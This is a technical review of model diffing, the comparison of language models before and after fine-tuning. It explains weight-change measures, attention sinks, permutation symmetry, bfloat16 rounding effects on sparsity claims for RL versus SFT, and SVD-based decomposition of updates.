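# Comparing two language models from the inside: changes in weights, representations and attention

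## What is compared, and when do two models line up?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Developers first train it at length on general text. They then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller amount of chosen material so that it follows instructions, declines certain requests or solves mathematics problems more reliably. Fine-tuning starts from the numbers already in the network and changes them, so a researcher can compare the two versions and look for what changed. The base model is the version before the fine-tuning under study, even if it had already been fine-tuned earlier, and the fine-tuned model is the version after it.

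Model diffing is the study of what changed inside a model between two versions. The name comes from the "diff" tools programmers use to list the lines that differ between two versions of a file. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group, in 2018. Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, gave an early public description in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). The hope was that an auditor could concentrate on how a model differs from a version already in use, just as a software reviewer reads only the changed lines. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, reserves the term for differences in features (internal representations of particular concepts) or circuits (groups of components that together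 produce a behaviour). In its wider sense, the term also covers simple measurements of weights, activations and attention.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the variant used in Meta's Llama models, whose design strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral.

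An embedding table turns each token into a vector of d_model numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two blocks, first attention and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each block F updates the residual stream h in the same way:

h ← h + F(RMSNorm(h))

RMSNorm rescales the vector to length √d_model, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a normalisation weight. Blocks only add to the stream, so at any depth it equals the embedding plus the sum of all block outputs so far.

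Attention moves information between token positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. In each head, the query, key and value matrices (W_Q, W_K and W_V) turn the normalised vector at every position into a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of a token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token, then divides each result by √d_head, where d_head is the number of entries in the query. A softmax turns these scores into positive probabilities that sum to one, and this list of probabilities is called an attention row. The head averages the values, weighted by these probabilities, and an output matrix W_O maps the average back into the residual stream.

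The MLP works on each position separately. With h̃ for the normalised vector, it computes

W_down (SiLU(W_gate h̃) ⊙ (W_up h̃))

where SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gate and up matrices produce a longer vector, typically three or four times d_model, and the down matrix brings it back to size. Each entry of the longer vector is a hidden unit. After the last layer, a final normalisation and one more matrix give a score, or logit, for every item in the vocabulary, and a softmax over the logits gives the output distribution: the probabilities for the next token.

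The weights are all the learned numbers in these matrices and normalisations, and they stay the same for every text. The activations are the vectors that the model computes from a particular text using those weights.

### Kinds of fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply example answers, and training raises the probability of each next token in them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, each answer receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward can come from, for instance, a program that checks a calculation or a second model trained on human judgements. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

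Any of these can update every weight in the model. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) restrict the update by freezing the original matrix W and training only two thin matrices, B and A, whose scaled product is added to W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 16, that leaves 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.8%.

### Four levels of comparison

| Level | Quantities compared | What the comparison needs |
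|---|---|---|
| Weights | Each fine-tuned matrix minus the matching base matrix: the weight delta, ΔW | Both sets of weights; no prompts |
| Activations | The two models' vectors at the same layer and token | Both sets of weights, and the same tokens fed to both models |
| Attention | The two models' attention rows for the same head and token | Both sets of weights, and the same tokens fed to both models |
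| Outputs | The two models' logits or probabilities for the next token | The same tokens fed to both models; access to the outputs is enough |

Researchers in model merging, who combine trained networks by arithmetic on their weights, call the full set of weight deltas a task vector (Crisostomi, 2026, *Model Merging*). A weight comparison covers the whole model at once, but it doesn't show which texts the change affects. Comparisons at the other levels do, but their results hold only for the prompts used. *Diff Mining* (2026) works at the output level. It takes the two models' logits on the same contexts and ranks vocabulary items by how much the fine-tuned model's predictions differ from the base model's.

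Researchers run both models over the same fixed text, which may be an answer that one of them produced earlier, because each activation depends on all the tokens up to its position. If each model wrote its own answer, the texts would diverge at the first different token, and any later difference in activations could come from the text as well as from the training. Since no token can attend to later ones, a single pass through each model gives a valid comparison at every position. Letting each model write freely makes sense only when researchers want to study the finished answers themselves.

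### Attention sinks and massive activations

In trained transformers, attention sinks and massive activations can dominate an average over tokens. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much of the attention regardless of the text. Massive activations are extreme values in a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few tokens, often several orders of magnitude larger than the other values. The two tend to occur at the same tokens.

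Massive activations depend far more on a token's position than on its meaning. Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary item at the start of the input in seven Llama and Qwen models. In every model, more than 98% of the items produced massive activations there, but they rarely did so at later positions. In Llama 2 7B, the extreme values enter at the fourth of 64 blocks, the MLP of the second layer, and a late block cancels them by adding values of opposite sign. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports a matching jump in the same model: attention to the first token is low in the initial layers and spikes around layer 2, along with the length of that token's vector. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger to a single coordinate of the input to the MLP where the extreme values arise.

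Attention sinks can exist without massive activations. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and added a second normalisation after each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of how often sinks occur only fell from 46.0% to 44.7%. A comparison of two models therefore has to check for both.

The first token can make two models look more similar than they are. Suppose its residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the others equal to 1, and fine-tuning flips the sign of every coordinate except the large one. The cosine similarity of the two vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is (1,000,000 − 4,095) / (1,000,000 + 4,095), or about 0.992, although 4,095 of the 4,096 coordinates have changed sign. Similarly, if an attention head puts 90% of its attention on the first token in both models,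 only the remaining 10% can differ, however much fine-tuning rearranged it. It is safer to report the first token separately, or to leave it out and state the omission.

### Why the two models need a common ancestor

When we subtract one matrix from another, we assume that entries in the same position have the same role in both models. This is false for two networks trained from separate random starts, as we can see in a network with just two hidden units.

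In a plain MLP with one input matrix W₁ and one output matrix W₂, a function called ReLU is applied between them and replaces negative numbers with zero. If W₁ has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and W₂ is the single row (1, 2), then for the input (2, 5) the hidden units are 6 and 5, and the output is 1·6 + 2·5 = 16.

Swapping the two hidden units exchanges the rows of W₁, giving (0, 1) and (3, 0), and the entries of W₂, giving (2, 1). The same input then yields hidden values 5 and 6 and the output 2·5 + 1·6 = 16. For the input (−1, 4), both versions give 8. The two versions agree on every input because ReLU acts on each unit separately and the final sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

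Although the function has not changed, the weights look quite different. The delta of W₁ has the rows (−3, 1) and (3, −1). Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is √20 ≈ 4.47, compared with √10 ≈ 3.16 for W₁ itself. The relative weight change ρ is the first norm divided by the second, or about 1.41 (141%). The cosine similarity of the two versions of W₁, treating each matrix as one long vector, is exactly 0.

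Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) give the general rule in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*. If P is a matrix that reorders the hidden units of a layer, replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ leaves the input–output mapping unchanged. In a gated MLP, P multiplies the gate and up matrices on the left, and Pᵀ multiplies the down matrix on the right. A layer of n hidden units has n! orderings, or 3,628,800 for ten units.

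*Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) points out that multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix R and W_K by the inverse transpose of R leaves the product W_QW_Kᵀ, on which the attention scores depend, unchanged. (Llama models rotate queries and keys according to token position before comparing them, which narrows the choice of R but still leaves some freedom.) The residual stream has no fixed axes in principle either. Once the normalisation weights have been folded into the matrices that follow them, one can rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the output. Comparing activations coordinate by coordinate therefore also assumes that the models share a common origin. For unrelated models, researchers use measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is unaffected by rotation. Output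 distributions can be compared directly as long as the vocabularies match.

Fine-tuning from a common base avoids the problem because training adjusts each weight in place and never deliberately reorders units. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) offers indirect support for this. It reports that averaging the weights of independently trained networks typically ruins performance, even when both perform well alone, while fine-tuned models merge considerably better. Researchers can also search for a reordering that aligns two unrelated networks, but this can fail. Ito and colleagues report that the usual method, which maximises the similarity of the weights, struggles when the networks learned from different data, such as handwritten digits for one and pictures of clothing for the other. When it is unclear whether two models share a base, tests of common origin come before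 subtracting one model's weights from the other's.

### What to align first

A comparison of two models with a documented common base can still show false differences, usually because of how the files store the models or how prompts are given to them.

- Tensor names and shapes. One file may hold the query, key and value matrices as a single block and another as three. A transposed matrix is harder to catch, since a square one passes any check of shape. The normalisation weights also need care: some tools fold them into the next matrix, and they must do so for both models or for neither.
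- Resized vocabularies. Developers often add tokens that mark the turns of a conversation, which adds rows to the embedding table and to the output matrix. The comparison should match rows by token and keep to the tokens that both models have.
- Merged adapters. A LoRA fine-tune may arrive as a small separate file. Anyone who loads the main weights without it will find a delta of exactly zero. The scaled product BA has to go into W first, or serve as ΔW directly.
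- Numerical precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers lie roughly 0.4% to 0.8% apart, so rounding can erase a smaller change or inflate it to a full step. Converting both models to 32 bits before subtracting prevents further error but cannot restore what the stored file has lost.

Chat templates are the most awkward item, because there may be no clean solution. A template wraps a user's message in special marker tokens, which a base model may never have learned to handle. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reports this problem with Google's Gemma 2. The official template often broke the base model, and applying it only to the instruction-tuned model would have put different tokens in front of the same message. The replicators instead gave both models plain "User" and "Assistant" labels. They were not sure this was principled,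 because they suspected that some of what chat training adds is most active on the marker tokens they had removed.

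## How much do the weights change?

The weight delta ΔW of a single matrix can have tens of millions of entries, so researchers summarise it in one or two numbers. Depending on the measure, the same delta can look like a change of 10%, 5% or 0.5%.

### Measures of size

Suppose the base matrix W₀ is 2 by 2 with every entry equal to 5, and fine-tuning adds a matrix ΔW with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The fine-tuned matrix W₁ then has rows (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5). In the table, ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm and the matrix has m rows and n columns.

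| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the delta, ‖ΔW‖ | Square root of the sum of the squared entries of ΔW | 1 |
| Relative weight change, ρ | ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W₀‖ | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| Root-mean-square (RMS) change | ‖ΔW‖ / √(mn) | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Cosine similarity of the flattened matrices | Sum of the products of matching entries of W₀ and W₁, divided by ‖W₀‖‖W₁‖ | 100 / (10 × √101) ≈ 0.995 |
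| Relative gap ratio | Sum of the absolute entries of ΔW, divided by the sum of the absolute entries of W₀ and W₁ together | 2/40 = 0.05 |

The norm of the difference is easy to confuse with the difference of the norms. In the example, ‖W₁‖ is √101, or about 10.05, so the norms differ by only 0.05 although the delta has a norm of 1. The difference of the norms can never exceed the norm of the delta, and it can be zero even when every entry has changed. Swapping two hidden units, as in the earlier small MLP example, does not change the norm of the matrix.

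The relative gap ratio is half of ρ in the example. The ratio is roughly half whenever the entries of ΔW and W₀ follow distributions of the same shape, because the denominator counts both models. The gap ratio is even smaller relative to ρ if a few entries account for most of the change, because ρ squares the entries, which gives large ones more weight than absolute values do. If the same ‖ΔW‖ is spread evenly over one entry in a hundred instead of all of them, the gap ratio is a tenth as large. A gap ratio from one study therefore cannot be compared directly with a ρ from another.

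### Why cosine similarity stays close to 1

Write ⟨A, B⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries of two matrices. An update is orthogonal to the base matrix when ⟨W₀, ΔW⟩ = 0. In that case

‖W₁‖² = ‖W₀‖² + 2⟨W₀, ΔW⟩ + ‖ΔW‖² = ‖W₀‖²(1 + ρ²)

⟨W₀, W₁⟩ = ‖W₀‖² + ⟨W₀, ΔW⟩ = ‖W₀‖²

and dividing the second line by ‖W₀‖‖W₁‖ gives

cosine = 1/√(1 + ρ²).

Cosine similarity hardly separates one fine-tune from another, because for a small relative change ρ it falls short of 1 by only about ρ²/2. A relative change of 0.1 gives a cosine of 0.995, and a relative change of 0.01 gives 0.99995. The tenfold difference in relative change becomes a hundredfold difference in the shortfall, but most tables give too few decimal places to show it.

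A reasonable starting assumption is that the update is orthogonal to the original weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, and two unrelated directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/4,096. The main exception is an update that rescales the matrix. If training multiplied every weight by 1.1, ρ would be 0.1 and the cosine between the update and the original weights would be exactly 1.

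The largest bfloat16 number below 1 is about 0.996, so a program that stores its result in bfloat16 rounds 0.99995 to 1. Calculating in 32 bits, as for the subtraction, and reporting ρ avoids this problem.

### Large matrices have large norms

The definition of the RMS change gives ‖ΔW‖ = RMS change × √(mn), so the raw norm grows with the number of entries even when each entry moves by the same amount. The next table assumes that every entry moves by 0.0001 and that the base weights have an RMS size of 0.02. Its matrix shapes are typical of a model with about 8 billion parameters in which several query heads share one key head.

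| Matrix | Shape | ‖ΔW‖ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 0.41 | 0.005 |
| MLP up | 14,336 × 4,096 | 0.77 | 0.005 |

Ranking these matrices by raw norm reflects only their shapes, and would wrongly suggest that fine-tuning mostly changed the MLP. Relative weight change removes the effect of the number of entries, but it depends on the size of the base weights. The same RMS change of 0.0001 in a matrix with an RMS size of 0.01 would give a ρ of 0.01, twice as high. Reporting the RMS change alongside ρ shows whether a difference in ρ comes from the change itself or from the size of the base weights.

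Summarizing the whole model in a single figure requires the same care. Pooling all entries before dividing gives the most influence to the matrices with the largest base norms, while averaging the separate values of ρ counts a small key matrix as much as a large MLP matrix.

### Counting the weights that change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) counted the weights that had changed instead of measuring the size of the delta. They compared published models before and after RL, in which they included preference methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO). They treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001.

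By that rule, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same during RL. The paper's headline claim that RL updates only 5% to 30% of the parameters is based on this result. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL for more than 8,000 steps without any supervised stage, 86.0% of the weights stayed the same. In the SFT stages examined, only 6% to 15% did.

They then repeated two of the training runs while freezing every weight outside the subset that had changed. The restricted models did slightly better than the fully trained ones. With PRIME, an RL method, the restricted model scored 72.2% on 500 competition mathematics problems, against 69.8% for the fully trained model. With DPO, it averaged 41.9% over five reasoning tests, against 40.3%. The restricted and fully trained models had 90.5% of their weights equal for PRIME and 94.0% for DPO. At a looser tolerance of 0.0001,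 all the weights counted as equal.

That last figure is weak evidence. Both runs used a peak learning rate of 0.0000005. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so a weight would need about 200 steps in the same direction to change by 0.0001. Many weights of the untrained base model might also count as equal at such a loose tolerance.

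The tolerance also affects the main count. When Mukherjee and colleagues tightened it to 0.00000001, the share of unchanged weights fell to between 50% and 88%. For one Mistral model trained with PPO, an older RL algorithm, it fell from 80.8% to 52.5%. The share falls because all these files store weights in bfloat16, whose values are closer together near zero. Below about 0.002, neighbouring values are less than 0.00001 apart, so a small weight can move to a new stored value and still count as unchanged under the looser tolerance of 0.00001.

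### What rounding hides

Rounding can also erase a change. A bfloat16 number has seven binary digits after the leading 1, so between 1/64 and 1/32 neighbouring values are 1/8,192, or about 0.00012, apart. Suppose a weight in that range is stored as 0.02002. If training adds 0.00005, the result rounds back to 0.02002 and the file shows no change. If it adds 0.00007, the result rounds up to 0.02014 and the file shows a change of 0.00012.

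*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general threshold. A weight has to move by 0.195% to 0.39% of its own size, depending on where it lies between two powers of two, before its stored value changes. If training made every weight 0.19% larger, the true ρ would be 0.0019 and the ρ computed from the files would be zero.

Training software often keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights while it runs, so small steps can add up before the final rounding if they go mostly in the same direction. At a learning rate of 0.000001, which Zhu and colleagues used, a weight near 0.02 needs about 61 full steps in one direction to cross the threshold of 0.00006. Over 1,000 steps, consistent updates could move it by as much as 0.001, but updates with random signs would typically leave it within about 0.00003 of its starting point, and the saved file would show no change.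 SFT commonly uses learning rates ten or more times higher, so about six steps or fewer would be enough.

To separate real changes in the files from the effect of a fixed tolerance, Zhu and colleagues recounted the changed weights, treating two bfloat16 weights as equal only when their stored values were identical. They applied this test to more recent models trained by RL with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer. Some of their results are below. GRPO and REINFORCE++ are RL algorithms, and the training data is mathematics, code or a mixture.

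| Base model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | SFT (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B) | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO (DeepScaleR) | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | REINFORCE++ (NV-ProRL-v2) | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT (Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT) | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | GRPO (Klear-Reasoner-8B) | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO (UloRL-A3B) | 91.7% |

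Across the full set of models, RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. RL still changed a smaller share than SFT, but that share ranged from 8% to 64%, so the claim that RL changes only 5% to 30% of the parameters does not hold for these models.

Even these figures include only the changes that appear in the stored files. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, so that more updates passed the rounding threshold, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that sparsity mostly vanished when the weights were kept in 32 bits, with no gain in task performance. Mukherjee and colleagues had concluded that about 70% of the parameters in their PRIME run remained untouched throughout training. The later results suggest that many such weights do change, but by too little for bfloat16 to record.

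### Where the changes fall

The changed weights are spread fairly evenly across layers. In the DPO and PRIME models that Mukherjee and colleagues broke down by layer and by matrix, nearly every attention and MLP matrix had a similar share of changed weights. The normalisation weights, by contrast, hardly changed.

Rounding may explain that exception. Developers usually start normalisation weights at 1, where bfloat16 values are at least 0.0039 apart. At the learning rate of 0.0000005 in the paper's own runs, a weight at 1 would need almost 4,000 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed. Counts of changed weights also do not measure how far those weights moved, so a flat profile of counts does not guarantee that ρ is equally flat.

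Within a matrix, the changes cluster in certain rows or columns. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In the matrices of one middle layer, this ratio averaged 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The shared changes formed stripes along rows of the query, key and value matrices and along columns of the attention output matrix. These stripes appeared early in training and grew denser but stayed in the same places.

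Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the base model. They argue that each RL step can shift the model's output distribution only a little. If K is the limit on that shift, measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, then the step's ΔW has a norm of at most about √(2K/μ), where μ is the smallest curvature of the divergence along the directions the update can take. The bound applies to a single step, so thousands of steps can still add up to a large change. An explicit penalty on the divergence seems to matter little, since Mukherjee and colleagues found 69.8% of the weights unchanged with it and 68.8% without it. This is compatible with the argument by Zhu and colleagues that the usual clipping of RL updates already limits each step.

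According to Zhu and colleagues, RL updates also avoid the principal directions of a weight matrix, while SFT updates do not. These directions come from the singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple maps. Each map takes one input direction to one output direction with a gain called a singular value, and the principal directions are those with the largest gains. They found that RL left the singular values almost unchanged and barely rotated the principal directions, while SFT rotated them much more. They also identified "principal weights", the weights that are largest when one rebuilds the matrix from its principal directions alone. RL changed these weights less often than chance would predict and changed weights close to zero more often.

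Two features of the measurements weaken this conclusion:

- Small weights have closer neighbours in bfloat16, so the same update is more likely to show up in them. Principal weights tend to be large, and a count of changed values will tend to miss updates to them. Removing the small weights from the principal set made the overlap with RL's changes drop further, which rounding would also predict.
- The rotation of the principal directions depends on the size of the update. A theorem that Zhu and colleagues use limits it to the largest singular value of ΔW divided by the gap between neighbouring singular values of W₀. A smaller ΔW permits less rotation, whatever its direction.

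Their training experiment is more direct because it doesn't rely on counting changes. They ran RL on the 1.5-billion-parameter model while training only half of the weights. After 320 steps, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 53.8% when they trained only the principal half, 55.4% when they trained only the other half, and 57.4% when they trained all the weights. After 500 steps, the figures were 55.4%, 56.9% and 58.6%. Training the principal half gave lower accuracy than training the other half both times, but the gap was only about 1.5 points, and the tables don't show how much results varied between repeated runs.

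In another experiment, they rotated or reordered the internal coordinates of two attention layers in Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance level in those layers only. This confirms that the stripes depend on the base model's coordinates. It doesn't establish why the stripes arise, because a rotation spreads each feature over new positions, which would break them up under most explanations.

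### How few output tokens shift

RL's effect on the output distribution is concentrated too. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it by RL. One was trained with DAPO, which has no explicit divergence penalty, and the other, SimpleRL, with the more constrained GRPO. Each RL model wrote 32 answers to every problem in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The researchers then ran the base model over the same answers and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the base and RL models' next-token distributions at each token. This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most ln 2, about 0.693.

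The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and at more than 98% for SimpleRL. The average divergence was highest near the start of an answer and rose again slightly towards the end.

The method favours low divergences because Meng and colleagues kept only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 70%, before comparing the distributions. They did this to match the way they sampled the answers. If a token has a probability of 75% in the base model and 99% in the RL model, only that token is kept in both, and the divergence is exactly zero. If there were only one other possible token, the divergence between the full distributions would be 0.077. The researchers also checked other cut-offs and estimates of the full distributions, and still found sparsity.

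The few positions that do shift have a large effect on accuracy. In one test, the base model wrote each answer, except that the RL model supplied the next token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. With SimpleRL, replacing about 38 tokens per answer, or 3.9%, raised accuracy from 8.2% to over 25%, about what the RL model achieves alone. With DAPO, replacing about 280 tokens, or 7.8%, raised it from 8.2% to over 44%. Conversely, putting about 29 base-model tokens into each SimpleRL answer brought accuracy back down to the base level. Averaging the divergence over all tokens would largely hide these positions.

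A sparse change in the outputs can come from a change throughout the weights. Suppose a small shift across the network lowers one token's logit by 0.5 relative to its only rival. The token's probability falls from 99.9% to 99.8% if the model strongly favored it, but from 50% to 38% if the two tokens were tied. Meng and colleagues found that most low-divergence positions were ones where the models were already confident, although DAPO also overturned some confident predictions.

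SFT on the same base model produced a wider spread of divergences and many more positions with high values. The texts may account for part of this because, as the researchers note, the base model can be less certain when predicting the SFT model's answers.

### Is the smaller change due to RL itself?

RL usually changes fewer weights than SFT, and by smaller amounts. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) report in *GRRR* that SFT often has larger relative weight changes. But developers tend to run the two methods with different learning rates, data and numbers of steps, and any of these could account for some of the gap.

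Performance gain alone does not seem to explain why SFT changes more weights than RL. Zhu and colleagues compare two models trained from Qwen3-14B-Base that perform similarly in mathematics. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while RL left 68.3% unchanged and rotated the principal directions less. However, this is only one pair, and the two models may also have differed in learning rate and number of training steps.

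More training steps change more weights, at least early on. Across 21 saved versions of a PRIME run, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the share of unchanged weights fell and then levelled off at around 80%. The learning rate is a more plausible explanation for the sparsity, since raising it removed most of the sparsity in Zhu and colleagues' RL runs.

How many weights change may depend more on the source of the training text than on the training method. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 91.2% of the weights in Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed unchanged after a form of SFT in which the model samples its own answers and trains on the correct ones. That is as high a share as in most RL runs. DPO on text unlike the model's own output left only about 7% unchanged, compared with 81.4% for a model that had gone through SFT before DPO. Their explanation is that a model needs little adjustment to raise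 the probability of text it was already likely to produce. The models and training settings also differed between these cases, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the text.

Neither Mukherjee and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues compare RL and SFT at the same learning rate and number of steps. A fair test would start both from the same base model, use the same prompts, optimiser settings and number of steps, and save the weights in 32 bits. It would need two SFT runs, one on another model's answers and one on the base model's own correct answers, and would compare ρ at equal accuracy as well as at equal numbers of steps.

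## What kind of change is made to the weight matrices?

Two weight deltas with the same norm can have different effects. One may strengthen what a matrix already does, while the other changes the kind of output it produces for the same input. Singular value decomposition (SVD) distinguishes the two cases.

### A matrix as a list of directions and strengths

SVD breaks a matrix into simple maps, each of which takes an input direction v to an output direction u with a strength σ, the singular value. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. This is written W = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are the input directions, the columns of U are the output directions, and the diagonal entries of Σ are the strengths.

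A base matrix W₀ with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 4) and the input (1, −1) into (2, −2), so its list has two entries.

| Input direction | Output direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 1)/√2 | 4 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | (1, −1)/√2 | 2 |

The input and output directions coincide here because the matrix is symmetric. In a trained weight matrix they usually differ.

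Delta A has the rows (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2), and delta B has the rows (0.2, 0.2) and (−0.2, −0.2). Both have a norm of 0.4 and a relative weight change of 0.4/√20, or about 0.089. With A, the input (1, 1) gives (4.4, 4.4) instead of (4, 4), so the first strength has risen from 4 to 4.4. With B, the same input gives (4.4, 3.6). B keeps the original response and adds (0.4, −0.4), which lies along the second output direction, so an input that used to produce output only along the first output direction now produces output along both.

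The singular values barely register B. They move from 4 and 2 to about 4.03 and 1.99.

### Effective rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. Rank is not very informative for a delta computed from stored files, because rounding alone makes nearly all the singular values nonzero. Effective rank instead estimates how many directions account for most of the change. Its definitions use squared singular values, which add up to the squared Frobenius norm.

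- The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them.
- The participation ratio is 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is each direction's share of the squared norm.

For W₀, the squared singular values are 16 and 4, or 0.8 and 0.2 of their sum. The stable rank is 20/16 = 1.25, and the participation ratio is 1/(0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 1.47. Ten equally strong directions would give 10 on both measures. The participation ratio is never lower than the stable rank.

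### Splitting an update in the base model's frame

Qi and colleagues use the base matrix's singular directions as a fixed coordinate system, or frame, for the update. They compute

P = U₀ᵀ ΔW V₀

where the entry in row i and column j gives the strength with which the update sends input direction j to output direction i. For delta A, P has a single nonzero entry, 0.4, on the diagonal. For delta B, the 0.4 is in the second row and first column. The method, GRRR, splits every update into three parts:

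- The diagonal part, U₀ diag(P) V₀ᵀ, changes the strength of existing input–output pairs ("reshaping").
- The off-diagonal part, U₀ (P − diag(P)) V₀ᵀ, connects existing input directions to other existing output directions ("rotation").
- The outside part, ΔW − U₀PV₀ᵀ, is whatever the frame cannot express ("routing").

When a matrix has fewer rows than columns, an update can have a part that lies outside the span of the matrix's old input directions. For example, if W₀ has the rows (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), it ignores its third input. An update that puts 0.4 in the third column makes the matrix respond to that input, which no mixture of its two old input directions can do. Likewise, a 1,024 by 4,096 key matrix can read at most 1,024 independent directions of the residual stream, so an update can make it read directions it previously ignored.

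For a square matrix, the outside part is zero because U₀ and V₀ cover every direction. U₀U₀ᵀ and V₀V₀ᵀ are then both the identity matrix, so U₀PV₀ᵀ = U₀U₀ᵀ ΔW V₀V₀ᵀ = ΔW.

The squared norms of the three parts add up to ‖ΔW‖². The directions in the frame have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so the part inside the frame has the same norm as P. The diagonal and off-diagonal parts divide the entries of P between them, so their squared norms add up to ‖P‖². If R is the outside part, then U₀ᵀRV₀ = P − P = 0. The inner product of R with any matrix inside the frame is therefore zero, so there is no cross term when the squared norms of the inside and outside parts are added.

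How an update divides among the three parts depends heavily on the shape of the matrices. In OLMo 2 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, the attention matrices are square and the MLP matrices measure 4,096 by 11,008 (or the reverse). A purely random update would have about 27% of its squared norm outside the frame, averaged over the seven matrices in a layer. Qi and colleagues measured 26% to 27% in these models for both SFT and RL updates, and they attribute the split mostly to shape.

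The diagonal share is more revealing because it would be tiny by chance alone. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, only 4,096 of the 16.8 million entries, or 0.02%, are on the diagonal. The measured share was 0.1% or less in 14 of 17 RL updates, but it reached 14.9% and 20.4% in two SFT runs that trained on long reasoning.

### What happens without the diagonal part

The study covers 29 transitions between successive models in 12 training chains, each a base model followed by one or more stages of fine-tuning. The models come from eight families and have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In every transition, the cosine similarity between the lists of singular values before and after training exceeded 0.9999.

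The cosine can stay close to 1 even when singular values change noticeably. Multiplying a whole matrix by 1.1 leaves it at exactly 1, and delta A, which raises one of two singular values by 10%, gives 0.9993. Qi and colleagues also report the largest change in any singular value as a percentage of the largest singular value. This averaged 0.03% or less in the 12 stages that followed SFT, but 7.9% and 8.6% in the two SFT runs with large diagonal parts.

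To find out whether the diagonal part matters, they added only the other two parts to the base model and tested the result on five mathematics benchmarks. Of the 28 transitions they tested, 25 had improved the average score by at least one point. In 24 of those 25, the model without the diagonal part scored within 4.3 points of the fully trained model.

However, the whole improvement was smaller than 4.3 points for seven of the 25. For example, RL raised MiMo-7B from 65.6 to 69.1, and removing the diagonal part lowered the score to 67.0, leaving less than half of the gain. The large improvements are more convincing. SFT raised MiMo-7B-Base from 9.6 to 65.6, and the model scored 66.8 without the diagonal part. But removing that part took away only about 0.5% of the update's squared norm.

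The test is more informative for the two SFT runs with large diagonal parts, but their results conflict. For Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT, removing the diagonal part lowered the score from 60.4 to 56.1, whereas removing a random component of the same norm lowered it to 45.2. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, removing the diagonal part lowered the score by 20.3 points, from 49.2 to 28.9, which is below the base model's 31.3, whereas removing the random component lowered it by only 5 points.

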